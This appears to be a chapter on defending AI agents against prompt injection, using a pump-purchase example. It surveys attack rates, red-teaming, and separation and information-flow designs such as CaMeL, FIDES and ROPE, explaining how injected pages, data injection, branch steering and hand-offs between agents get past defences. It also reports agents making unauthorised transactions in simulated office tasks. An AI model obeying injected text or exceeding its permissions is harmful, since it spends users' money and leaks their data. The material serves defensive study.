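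A method called structured queries makes the boundary between instructions and data harder to forge. The developer reserves certain symbols for the boundary, and a filter deletes them from every incoming document. The developer also trains the model on examples in which the data contains an instruction and the correct response ignores it. The filter is ordinary software and can remove the reserved symbols every time, but the model only learns a tendency to respect the boundary and may fail on a document unlike those in its training.

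Research by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, which Willison summarises, suggests why this tendency is unreliable. Models such as gpt-oss-20b inferred a text's role partly from its style, and could give style more weight than the tags around the text. The authority these models gave a source therefore depended partly on how it was written. When the researchers changed the style of attacks but not their meaning, the average success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

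Developers also train models to rank instructions, with the developer's system prompt first, then the user's messages, then documents and other tool results. The model sees conflicts between these levels and earns a reward for following the higher one. It also needs examples in which a document's steps serve the user's request, or it would refuse to follow a setup guide that the user asked it to use.

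OpenAI tests this ranking with direct attacks, which the user types, and indirect attacks, which appear in documents. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones. Indirect attacks are probably harder to resist because documents often contain instructions the agent should follow, so the model can't simply learn to ignore them all.

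Developers can't write enough of these conflicts by hand. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained to attack OpenAI's other models. GPT-Red trains against models that try to resist it, and both sides improve. OpenAI then trains new models on GPT-Red's successful attacks.

An agent can also exceed its authority when nobody is attacking it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes simulated office tasks with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. When the models were given a written policy on when to ask the user for approval, the rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and from 6.8% to 4.3% for GPT-6 Astra.

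### Attack success rates in 2026

A system card is a developer's published report of a model's safety tests. The table gives figures for indirect injection from the cards for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, and Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July. The Claude figures are as reported in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, supplied some of the tests.

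| Model | Test | What counts as a success for the attacker | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-Red's attacks | Each attempt, averaged | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Red's attacks | Each attempt, averaged | 0.21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan | At least one success in 15 attempts | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, with safeguards | 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan | At least one success in 15 attempts | 8.5% |
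| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's benchmark | Success after 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's benchmark | Success after 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | Any success | 0% |

The newer model did much better within each test, and the improvement is too large to dismiss. Comparing developers is harder because the two companies may have used different selections of Gray Swan's attacks, as well as different tools and safeguards.

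Astra's 0.21% and 8.5% differ partly because they were counted differently. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 3% of the time. That is still below 8.5%, so Gray Swan's attacks were harder for Astra to resist than GPT-Red's. This isn't surprising, because OpenAI had trained Astra to resist GPT-Red. Gray Swan's test is probably the better guide to how Astra would do against an unfamiliar attacker.

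A good score for one model doesn't extend to the rest of its family. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks, the same as Astra, but let through 2.87% of indirect ones, nearly 14 times Astra's rate.

None of the attacks in the 129 scenarios succeeded against Opus 5. If those scenarios were a random sample of the attacks it will face, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level. Attackers don't choose at random, so the true rate may be even higher.

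How often injected instructions succeed can depend as much on the task as on the model. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, the model in the email challenge, failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding setting. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of a later system card, gives rates in a browser test of 80.4% without safeguards and 7.4% with them, so a developer who had seen only the coding result would have badly misjudged how Opus 4.6 would handle a browser. One browser attack in 148 succeeded against Anthropic's later Mythos Preview without safeguards, and none did with them.

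### Attackers who adapt

Defences that do well on a fixed set of attacks often do much worse against someone who can study them and try again. OpenAI's recent models had nearly perfect scores on the usual tests, so the company dropped two of those tests from its system cards. Yet GPT-Red could beat its earlier models. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. The 6,000 failed emails are good evidence about the people who sent them but weaker evidence about an attacker with a tool like GPT-Red.

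Testing can also focus on the wrong kind of failure. In August 2026 Anthropic published an outside evaluation of auto mode, a setting in its coding agent, Claude Code, in which a second model checks actions before they run. None of the 720 attempts across 72 injection scenarios succeeded. Willison wanted more independent confirmation. Later that month a security researcher, Johann Rehberger, reported an attack on auto mode that worked about 80% of the time. After a reader objected, Willison agreed that it wasn't a classic prompt injection, because the model never obeyed an order from a website. The attacker had arranged the agent's surroundings so that an ordinary action did harm, which means an agent can obey only legitimate instructions and still do what an attacker wants.

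OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Willison accepts that training has made these attacks much harder, but still advises against deploying a system where a successful attack could cause irreversible damage.

### Small failure rates and many documents

Suppose an agent wrongly obeys 0.5% of the hostile documents it reads. This is close to Astra's result on Gray Swan's attacks, since 8.5% in 15 attempts works out at about 0.6% per attempt if the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one failure in *n* hostile documents is:

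1 − (1 − failure rate)ⁿ

For 1,000 documents, this is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or 99.3%. The table gives the result for other rates, including the two from GPT-Red's tests.

| Failure rate per hostile document | 10 documents | 100 documents | 1,000 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.77% | 32% | 98% | almost 100% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99.3% |
| 0.21% | 2% | 19% | 88% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

If source grades kept nine out of ten hostile documents away from the agent, it would read 100 instead of 1,000. At a failure rate of 0.5% per document, the chance of at least one failure would fall from 99.3% to 39%. A model with a tenth of the failure rate would reduce the risk by the same amount. But 39% is still a high risk when a single failure could lose a company its deposit.

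The calculation assumes that failures are independent, and real ones aren't. If they were, Opus 4.6's failure rate of 17.8% on a single attempt would have risen to 86% by the tenth. The measured rate was lower than that even after 200 attempts. Attacks probably failed nearly every time in some scenarios and succeeded early in others. The formula therefore overstates the risk for an agent that meets variations on the same attack. Failures also come in clusters when a company runs many copies of one model, because a document that fools one copy is likely to fool the others.

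How quickly an agent encounters a thousand hostile documents depends on what it reads. Khodayari and colleagues found injections in about eight pages per million in Common Crawl. At that rate, an agent reading random web pages would encounter a thousand injections in about 125 million pages. An email assistant can encounter them much faster, as the 6,000 attempts in Irarrázaval's challenge showed. At a failure rate of 0.5%, those emails would have produced about 30 leaks. They produced none, so that assistant's failure rate against those senders was almost certainly far lower. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) points out that an agent becomes a more valuable target as it does more of a user's work, so exposure may well grow as agents improve.

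The damage depends on what a failure allows. If 0.5% of attacks succeed, a thousand hostile invoices would produce five failures on average, whether or not the failures are independent. If each one redirects a £5,000 deposit, the company loses £25,000. If the model that reads invoices cannot change a payee, the same five failures might only produce five strange summaries.

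## Separating the model that reads from the model that acts

Denying the invoice reader the power to change a payee applies the principle of least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder described this principle in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), writing that every program and user should have only the rights the job requires. This limits the damage from a mistake and leaves fewer programs to inspect after a misuse. They recommended principles like this one because nobody knew how to build a system without flaws.

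*Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) applied the principle to OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers. The part that handles connections needed full control of its computer, for instance to start a session as any user. It also processed messages from strangers, so one programming error in handling them could give a stranger the same control.

Provos and colleagues divided the program in two. One half handles all the network traffic and can't open any files until a user has logged in. The other half, the monitor, has the special rights. When the first half needs to use those rights, it sends the monitor a request from a short list, and the monitor checks whether that request is valid at that stage of the login. For example, the first half can request a signature made with the computer's secret key, but it never receives the key.

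After the change, about two thirds of the code ran without special rights. The separation limited the damage from several errors that had let attackers take over computers, including some that nobody knew about when Provos and colleagues built it. Logging in did not take noticeably longer. An attacker who controlled the exposed part could still send the monitor malformed requests, so Provos and colleagues kept the list of allowed requests short and the checks strict.

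An agent can be split in a similar way, with one model reading documents and another making payments. But OpenSSH's requests have a fixed form that ordinary code can check, whereas a model that reads web pages normally writes prose. If the model that makes payments reads that prose, an instruction hidden on a web page may still reach it.

### Two models and a controller

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, suggested a way to keep such prose away from the acting model. A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but sees no text from documents. A quarantined model reads the documents and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, runs the tools and passes material between the models. For the pump order, they would work together like this:

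1. The company asks the privileged model to find a supplier for forty pumps and pay the deposit.
2. The privileged model requests a search. The controller fetches the four documents, stores them as `PAGE1` to `PAGE4`, and tells the privileged model only those names.
3. The privileged model asks the quarantined model to choose the best offer in the four pages and copy out the seller's account number. The controller fills in the text, runs the quarantined model and stores its answer as `ACCOUNT`.
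4. The privileged model requests a deposit to `ACCOUNT`. The controller inserts the real number when it makes the payment.

A hidden order to email the company's passwords to a stranger fails even if it fools the quarantined model, because that model has no email tool and the privileged model never sees the order. Willison lets the privileged model see the quarantined model's output only after the controller has checked that it exactly matches one of a fixed list of answers, such as "in stock" or "out of stock".

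However, the hidden order to change the payee could still succeed. The quarantined model chooses the number that goes into `ACCOUNT`, so a page that fools it can put the fraudster's number there, and the controller will pay the fraudster. Researchers at Google DeepMind described this flaw in 2025. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and the assistant looks up Bob's email address in a file of meeting notes. If an attacker has tampered with the notes, the document may go to the attacker.

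Willison had already called the 2023 proposal "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that lets document text reach the privileged model can undo the protection.

### Writing the plan first

To fix the flaw, the DeepMind researchers built a system called CaMeL, which Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains. The privileged model writes the whole plan as a program, in a restricted form of the Python language, before the system opens any document. For the pumps, the program might look like this:

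```
pages  = search("water pumps", quantity=40)
offers = [ask_quarantined_model("Find seller, price, refund, account", p)
          for p in pages]
best   = lowest_net_cost(offers)
pay_deposit(best.seller, best.account)
```

An interpreter, which is also ordinary software, then runs the program step by step. A web page can affect the values in `offers`, but it can't add a line that sends an email or makes a second payment. The interpreter also labels each value with its source, so when it reaches the last line, it can detect that the account number came from a web page. Suppose the company's policy lets the agent pay an account without approval only if the number is in its supplier records. The fraudster's number isn't there, so the interpreter stops and requests approval from an employee.

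None of this depends on a model detecting the attack, and Willison welcomed CaMeL as the first defence to claim strong guarantees. CaMeL may also help with privacy, because the quarantined model has the easier task and could be a small model on the user's own machine. The company that provides the privileged model would then never see the user's documents.

The protection for payments is only as good as the policies, though. The CaMeL paper acknowledges that somebody has to write and maintain them, and that people who must approve many actions tend to stop reading the requests. An employee who has approved fifty honest new suppliers may well approve the fraudster without reading the request.

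### What CaMeL costs

Researchers often test such designs on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated tasks in office work, banking, team chat and travel booking, with attacks planted in the results that tools return. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) reports AgentDojo results for the model Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without a defence, the agent completed 61.9% of the tasks, and 41.5% of the attacks succeeded. With CaMeL, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 30.9% of the tasks. To save computing costs, Hu and colleagues gave the planning model three attempts at a working program instead of ten. The reduced number of attempts explains little of the loss, since CaMeL's creators had reported a completion rate of about 35%.

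The loss occurs partly because the privileged model has to plan without seeing any results. An ordinary agent can notice that a page lists prices in euros and convert them, but a CaMeL program has to allow for this in advance. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that they had to describe the exact format of every tool's output before agents with CaMeL could complete a reasonable share of tasks.

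They then tested five models on 112 multi-step professional tasks. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Stronger models seem to write better plans, so this loss may continue to shrink. *ToolFence* (2026) also found CaMeL significantly slower than defences that filter text or change the prompt, because its programs are usually longer than an ordinary tool call.

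The benefit of separating the models is becoming harder to measure. Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo for teams of agents and found that CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. But GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL, so the test could show only CaMeL's drawbacks for that model. The researchers warn that attackers who adapt to the model might still succeed, and such attackers are the main reason to want a guarantee.

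### Other patterns

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six patterns, including CaMeL's approach and the dual-model design. All six follow the rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action. The table applies the other four to the pump order.

| Pattern | What it forbids | On the pump order | What the company loses |
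|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model may not see the results of its actions | The model turns "reorder the pumps" into one of a few preset commands | Any comparison of new offers |
| Plan, then execute | Documents may not change the list of actions | The model commits to "search, compare, pay" before it reads anything | Steps that turn out to be necessary later |
| Map-reduce | One document may not affect how the system handles another | A separate model scores each dealer's page, and ordinary code picks the highest score | Judgements that require reading two pages together |
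| Context minimisation | The user's wording may not affect the final answer | The system turns the request into a database search, then deletes the request before it writes a reply | Replies that refer to details of the request |

Context minimisation mainly protects against a malicious user, or an honest one who pastes in hostile text, so it does little against a fraudster's web page.

An agent limited to a fixed list of actions can still do harm, because a document may influence the details of each action. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that may only find and move files. A hidden instruction could make it find confidential files and move them to a public folder. The action selector avoids this by never letting the model read a document, but a purchasing agent is of little use if it can't read offers.

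"Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" considers it unlikely that general-purpose agents can give reliable safety guarantees with current kinds of language model. It recommends building agents for specific jobs and combining several patterns. For example, a purchasing agent could use map-reduce to score dealers and a CaMeL program to place the order.

### 649 attacks on an email assistant

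Cheng and Tsao's *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (March 2026) compared two parts of such a design separately. The attacks came from a contest in which people made 461,640 attempts to trick an email assistant into sending unauthorised messages. Cheng and Tsao took the 22,899 distinct attacks that had worked in the contest's first phase and tried them on a single OpenClaw agent running GPT-5 mini. Only 649 of them (2.8%) succeeded.

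They tested two changes against those 649 attacks. The first, isolation, replaced the single agent with two. A reader sees the emails but can only store a summary, and an actor can send email but sees only the summary. The second, structured output, made the summary a form with fields for the sender, subject, main content and any action items.

| Design | Successful attacks | Rate |
|---|---|---|
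| Single agent | 649 | 100% |
| Single agent with structured output | 92 | 14.18% |
| Isolation alone | 2 | 0.31% |
| Isolation and structured output | 0 | 0% |

Isolation clearly accounted for most of the protection. With structured output alone, the same agent read the hostile email and could send messages, and 28% of the attempts to steal data still succeeded. The difference between two successes and none could easily be chance, so the study is weak evidence that isolation also needs structured output.

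The improvement over a single agent is probably smaller than the table suggests. The single agent's attack success rate is 100% because Cheng and Tsao kept only the 649 attacks that had succeeded against it. Models vary from one run to the next, so the same agent might have resisted some of them on a second attempt.

People had also written these attacks for a different system that had no second agent to get past. In the full design, 63.7% of the reader's summaries still contained injected text, which the actor then read. Under Willison's pattern, the actor would not see that text. The text had lost most of its persuasive framing, but an attacker who knew about the form could write an order that looks like an ordinary action item. Cheng and Tsao did not test such attacks, and they say that the defence would weaken if one worked. They also didn't measure whether the assistant remained useful,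 and an actor that never sent any email would also have scored 0%.

### Short hints instead of a fixed plan

Hu and colleagues designed Twin Agent to recover the usefulness lost through separation. Its Safe Agent has the tools but can't see untrusted text. Its Explore Agent sees that text and everything the Safe Agent has done so far, but can't take any consequential action. Before each step, the Explore Agent may send the Safe Agent a hint about what to do next. Hints were limited to 100 characters in most tests and 200 on AgentDojo. Another model checks the hint for signs of injection, and the Safe Agent then chooses its own action.

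Because the Explore Agent has the information the Safe Agent already has, it can send only the missing fact, such as which file probably contains a bug, instead of summarising a whole document. Hints are limited in length for security, because Hu and colleagues had observed that attacks on the strongest models usually need a long persuasive text.

| Test | Model | Design | Tasks completed | Successful attacks |
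|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Gemini 2.5 Flash | No defence | 61.9% | 41.5% |
| AgentDojo | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Twin Agent | 62.9% | 0.1% |
| Software repair | GPT-5.2 | No defence | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| Software repair | GPT-5.2 | Two agents, no hints | 0% | 0% |
| Software repair | GPT-5.2 | Twin Agent | 62.5% | 0% |
| Finance and customer records | Gemini 3.5 Flash | No defence | 96.7% | 26.7% |
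| Finance and customer records | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Twin Agent | 93.3% | 3.3% |

On AgentDojo, Twin Agent completed twice as many tasks as CaMeL. Completion of the team-chat tasks fell from 90.5% to 66.7%, but gains in the other three groups offset this drop in the overall figure. In the software test, Twin Agent cost about twice as much to run as a single agent.

Twin Agent gives up CaMeL's guarantee in return, because the Safe Agent reads text that an attacker may have influenced. When Hu and colleagues attacked it with knowledge of its design, they got the Explore Agent to pass on a malicious hint every time. The Safe Agent eventually took the harmful action in 11 of 232 software tasks (4.7%). The attack never succeeded again when they reran those 11 tasks five times each, so the failures seem to be random, but an attacker who can send many bug reports needs only one of them to work.

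A short hint is also long enough to contain a lie. "The discount dealer refunds 90% of the price after three days, so it is cheapest" is only about 80 characters long and contains no instruction for the detector to find.

### False claims in permitted fields

CaMeL has the same weakness. If the fraudster's page promises to refund 90% of the price, the quarantined model copies that figure correctly into the refund field. The program then calculates that the fraudster has the lowest net cost and moves on to the payment, without departing from its plan.

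The company's policy would still require an employee to approve the payment, because the dealer's account isn't in the supplier records. But the employee would see a new supplier with the lowest net cost, which is what the company asked the agent to find, and might well approve it.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept similar limits in their examples. In their design for screening job applicants, a separate model reads each résumé, so instructions hidden in one can't cause the others to be rejected, but an applicant can still claim experience they don't have. Their product recommender stops a hostile review from affecting the scores of rival products, but the reviewer can still praise a bad product, a problem that existed before agents.

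Stricter fields can block hidden instructions, but they don't prevent false claims. If the refund field accepts only a whole number from 0 to 100, an instruction won't fit, but the fraudster can still enter a false value such as 90. If the company removed the field and compared prices alone, it would miss honest refunds, and the fraudster could quote a lower price. The agent needs some information from the page to compare offers, so it still has to check the claims in those fields against other evidence, as it would without separation.

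Attackers may also be able to pass off false data as a trustworthy record, such as the name of an email's sender. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, found that such attacks succeeded 49% of the time against an undefended agent running GPT-5.2, and 25% of the time against a version of CaMeL that separated the two models but didn't track data. The strictest version of CaMeL, which did track data, stopped all the attacks, but the agent completed only 36.5% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% when undefended.

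### Steps that depend on what a page says

Fixed plans also fail when the agent can't know the next step until it has read something. Suppose the manufacturer's page says that buyers of more than thirty pumps must request a quote. The program above has no line for requesting a quote, so it would either fail or pay the wrong price. The agent could write a new plan after reading the page, but then the page would influence the plan, which CaMeL is designed to prevent.

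The privileged model could instead write a plan that requests a quote if the page requires one and otherwise pays the deposit. The page's content then determines which happens. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering and don't count it as a breach of the guarantee, because both branches were in the original plan. It can still do harm. If the plan is to use a new account whenever the seller announces one, the fraudster only has to announce one. The company would need to make sure every branch is safe even when an attacker chooses it.

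In some jobs, the untrusted text defines the task. The clearest example is the software test, where the bug reports came from strangers. When Hu and colleagues hid the reports from the acting agent and allowed no hints, it repaired nothing. A fixed plan would also fail when a user asks the agent to follow a setup guide, because a plan written without reading the guide can't include its steps.

Newer tests give such jobs more weight. *StepGuard* (2026) describes AgentDyn, a benchmark with long shopping and programming tasks in which the agent has to change its plans along the way and some third-party instructions are helpful. A design that did well on AgentDojo by ignoring every instruction in a document could do badly on AgentDyn.

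### Handing work to another agent

Separation can also fail when one protected agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents, each with its own CaMeL protection, and asked the team to send a summary of job applicants to a coworker on Slack. One agent read the applicant database, another coordinated the work and the third sent messages. The database contained a hidden instruction to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

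The first two agents kept to their plans, but the coordinator put the database text, including the hidden order, into its request to the third agent. That agent treated everything in the request as coming from its user. It wrote a two-step plan, sent the summary to Julie, and then emailed the details to the outsider. Every attack that still got past CaMeL in the larger test worked this way.

A company could easily make the same mistake with a research agent and a payment agent. If the research agent's summary of the fraudster's page becomes part of the payment agent's instructions, the payment agent receives the hidden order about the payee as if it came from the company.

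Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by splitting each message between agents into two parts. One part contains instructions, and the interpreter keeps all text from tools out of it. The other contains data, which the receiving agent's planning model never sees. With this change, no attack succeeded against any of the five models, and the average completion rate on the professional tasks fell by only another 3.2 points. However, both agents have to keep the two parts separate. If the payment agent belongs to a bank that accepts only a single block of text, the company's agent cannot tell it which words came from a stranger's web page.

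## Labels that follow the data, and whether a grade may set them

The bank's agent could treat a stranger's words more cautiously if each piece of text arrived with a label showing its source. Information-flow control attaches such labels to data, carries them through every step, and uses them to allow or block actions. CaMeL does this for the values in its programs, but the method is much older than language models.

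Dorothy Denning published the mathematical basis of information flow control in 1976. In her model, labels form a lattice, an ordered set in which any two labels have a combined label that is just restrictive enough to cover both. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the two kinds of label that agents mostly use. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label records who may read it.

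*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of K. J. Biba's 1977 integrity rules to agents. Under these rules, a program that reads data below its own integrity level drops to that level, and no program may change anything above its level. An agent that reads a stranger's web page therefore becomes untrusted and may not take actions reserved for trusted programs.

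### Labels on the pump order

The purchasing agent might start with these labels:

| Data | Integrity | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| The company's request and budget | Trusted | Purchasing and finance staff |
| The company's supplier records | Trusted | Purchasing staff |
| The four web documents | Untrusted | Anyone |

When the agent combines data, the result is untrusted if any input was untrusted, and only people allowed to read every input may read the result. A comparison that draws on all three rows is therefore untrusted, and only purchasing staff may read it.

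Before each tool call, ordinary software checks the labels against a policy. Suppose the company allows a payment only if everything that led to it is trusted, and allows an email only if the recipient may read everything in it. Once the agent has read the fraudster's page, its request to pay the fraudster is untrusted, and the software blocks it however persuasive the page was. The software also blocks an email that would tell the dealer the company's budget. But it blocks a legitimate deposit to the manufacturer too, because the agent read the manufacturer's price on a web page.

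The check on readers can protect secrets even when nobody injects an instruction. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) had an attacker ask an agent to fill in its part of a shared document. The agent didn't treat this as a request for private information and leaked 52.2% of the protected items. A label check outside the model cut the leak rate to 0.5%.

### FIDES

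Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a Microsoft system that tries to keep the protection without blocking so many honest actions. It labels the decision to call a tool separately from each value in the call, and hides untrusted text from the model that makes the decisions. On the pump order it could work like this:

1. The planning model requests a search. The results are untrusted, so FIDES stores them in variables and shows the model only the variables' names.
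2. The planning model asks an isolated model, which has no tools, which of the company's existing suppliers is cheapest. It allows only three answers: the manufacturer, a certain wholesaler, or neither.
3. The planning model looks at the answer. The answer's label says that it is untrusted, but also that it is one of three fixed options, and the company's policy may accept that for a payment.
4. The planning model requests the deposit, using the account number in the supplier records.

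Unlike CaMeL, FIDES doesn't need the whole plan at the start, because the model can choose step 4 after seeing the answer to step 2. A false price can still change which answer the isolated model gives, but the money would go to a supplier the company already knows.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks, none succeeded against either. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed when nobody attacked.

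| Design | Office work | Travel | Banking | Team chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

FIDES recovered about eight percentage points of the loss on average. With o1, a stronger model at the time, FIDES's advantage over the ordinary agent with checks grew to 16 points, and current models would probably do better. A better model can't recover everything, though, because the policy forbids some tasks. In many of the banking tasks, the agent must read a file and follow its instructions, but reading the file blocks the payment.

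Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it. The zero therefore shows that the checks work when the labels are right, but it is weak evidence that they would work for a company that has to guess where attacks will come from. Costa and colleagues also left out the fixed-answer restriction in step 2, because most of the benchmark's tasks didn't need it.

FIDES also tracks only direct flows of data, so it can miss a page that steers the agent into one branch of a plan. *SPA* (2026) closes this gap by giving every step inside a branch the label of the condition that led to it. Costa and colleagues considered tracking indirect flows too restrictive for most purposes. In a test of 400 scenarios in *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), FIDES-style tracking missed 23 of 40 indirect flows and raised false alarms in 94 of 140 scenarios where the untrusted data had no influence.

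### ROPE

*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent read anything and checks only the sensitive values the agent puts into consequential calls. Before the task starts, a model called the router picks a rule for each of these values. The router reads the user's request but no web pages or emails. The table shows four of the rules, applied to the pump order.

| A value may come from | Example |
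|---|---|
| The user's request only | The number of pumps |
| The request, or a source that the user named and the platform can authenticate | An account number in a verified email from a colleague whom the user told the agent to consult |
| The request, or the user's own protected records | The account that the company paid last year |
| Anywhere | The wording of a covering letter |

When the agent requests a payment, ordinary software checks whether the account number appears as a complete string, not as part of a longer one, in a source that the rule accepts. Similarly, a record that mentions `notevil.com` doesn't justify using `evil.com`. The software sorts text by where it came from and never interprets it, so a fraudster can't change its decision about an account number by rewording the page. The payment fails because the fraudster's number appears only on the fraudster's page.

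Ma and colleagues tested ROPE on AgentDyn, the benchmark whose tasks force agents to change their plans. An undefended agent running GPT-4o-mini completed 46.7% of the tasks, and 49.6% of attacks against it succeeded. With ROPE, it completed 36.7% of the tasks, and 0.3% of attacks succeeded. Among the other defences with low attack success rates, DRIFT completed the most tasks, at 18.3%, and CaMeL completed none.

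Most of ROPE's refusals occur because the agent needs a detail that appears only in a document someone could have altered. In one task, a user asks the agent to fetch an electricity bill and pay it. The payee's account number appears only in the bill, so ROPE refuses the payment even though there has been no attack. The company would have the same problem with every new supplier.

ROPE let through 51 attacks across all the models and both benchmarks. In 23 of them, the agent recommended a hotel that an attacker had promoted. No tool call was involved, so ROPE had nothing to check. In another 21, the agent sent attacker-chosen content, such as a phishing link, to a recipient the user had approved, which a rule about recipients can't catch.

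### Conflux

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, use the names of the people behind the data as its label. An organisation usually already has a system that records what each person may do. Conflux collects everyone whose information influenced an action, and allows the action only if every one of them has permission to take it:

permitted actions = the actions permitted to *every* person who influenced the agent

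Suppose Ava asks an agent to update a customer's record using a report by Ben. The agent may do so only if both Ava and Ben have permission to update that record. This rule doesn't require a test for malicious text, because a stranger who gets an instruction into the report is added to the list of people who need permission, and the stranger doesn't have it.

Under this rule, the agent can't pay the deposit on the pump order once it has read the manufacturer's price list, because the manufacturer has no right to spend the company's money. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt suggest planning the order of reading, so that an agent acts before it reads documents it doesn't need for that action. This would help an agent that has to pay a known bill and then summarise a newsletter, but not one that has to read the prices to know whom to pay.

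They prove that no action can exceed the permissions of anyone who influenced it, provided the record of influence is complete. Ava could make the record incomplete by copying a stranger's text into a new document that lists only her as its author. A mail gateway could also do so by forwarding one message and suppressing another, because it influences the agent without writing anything.

In 351 symbolic test cases, checking only the person who made the request let all 48 dangerous actions through. Counting everyone who *might* have written to a document stopped all 48, but also refused 35 of 208 legitimate tasks. Counting only authenticated contributors stopped all 48 and refused no legitimate tasks, so better records of authorship would reduce wrongful refusals. Because these cases were symbolic and the live runs available so far only read data, nobody knows how Conflux affects an agent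 that makes payments.

### Attackers who study the defence

Developers of defences outside the model have mostly tested them on fixed sets of attacks. Narisetty and colleagues warn that defences inside the model also looked strong on such sets, until attackers adapted to them and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of a group of twelve defences. In June 2026 they published an adaptive test of one outside defence, Progent, which checks every tool call against written rules. A language model writes those rules and may loosen them during the task. The attack targeted that model by describing the harmful action as a necessary step that someone had already approved.

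Over three runs with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adaptive attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time. The share of tasks completed under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%. Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a company that sells agent security, caution that the adaptive attack may have been weak because its politer wording made the agent less likely to obey.

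Ma and colleagues' later test supports that doubt. They had a program rewrite each attack over six rounds against the running defence. More than 12% of attacks then succeeded against Progent on two of the three models tested. On Qwen3-235B, the attack success rate rose from 7.1% to 28.5% against DRIFT but hardly changed against ROPE. DRIFT and Progent both let a model read the attacker's text when it judges actions or updates the rules, and ROPE doesn't, which probably explains much of the difference. An outside group should repeat the comparison, since Ma and colleagues were testing their own system.

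Narisetty and colleagues did not test CaMeL or FIDES, but they argue that designs of this kind share some weak assumptions. The designs depend on someone labeling data correctly when it enters the system. Most also trust whatever the user types, although users paste in text from strangers. In the deployed form of FIDES, they report, data counts as trusted if a developer forgets to label it. Treating unlabeled data as untrusted instead blocks legitimate actions without anyone noticing, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026).

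### Why everything ends up untrusted

Labels spread because combining data can make a label more restrictive but never less. If the purchasing agent reads one forum post and saves a note, the note is untrusted. If next week's plan draws on that note, the plan is untrusted too, and so is the work of any other agent that receives it. Adding trusted documents doesn't remove the label, since the forum post is still among the inputs. Researchers call this label creep, or label explosion.

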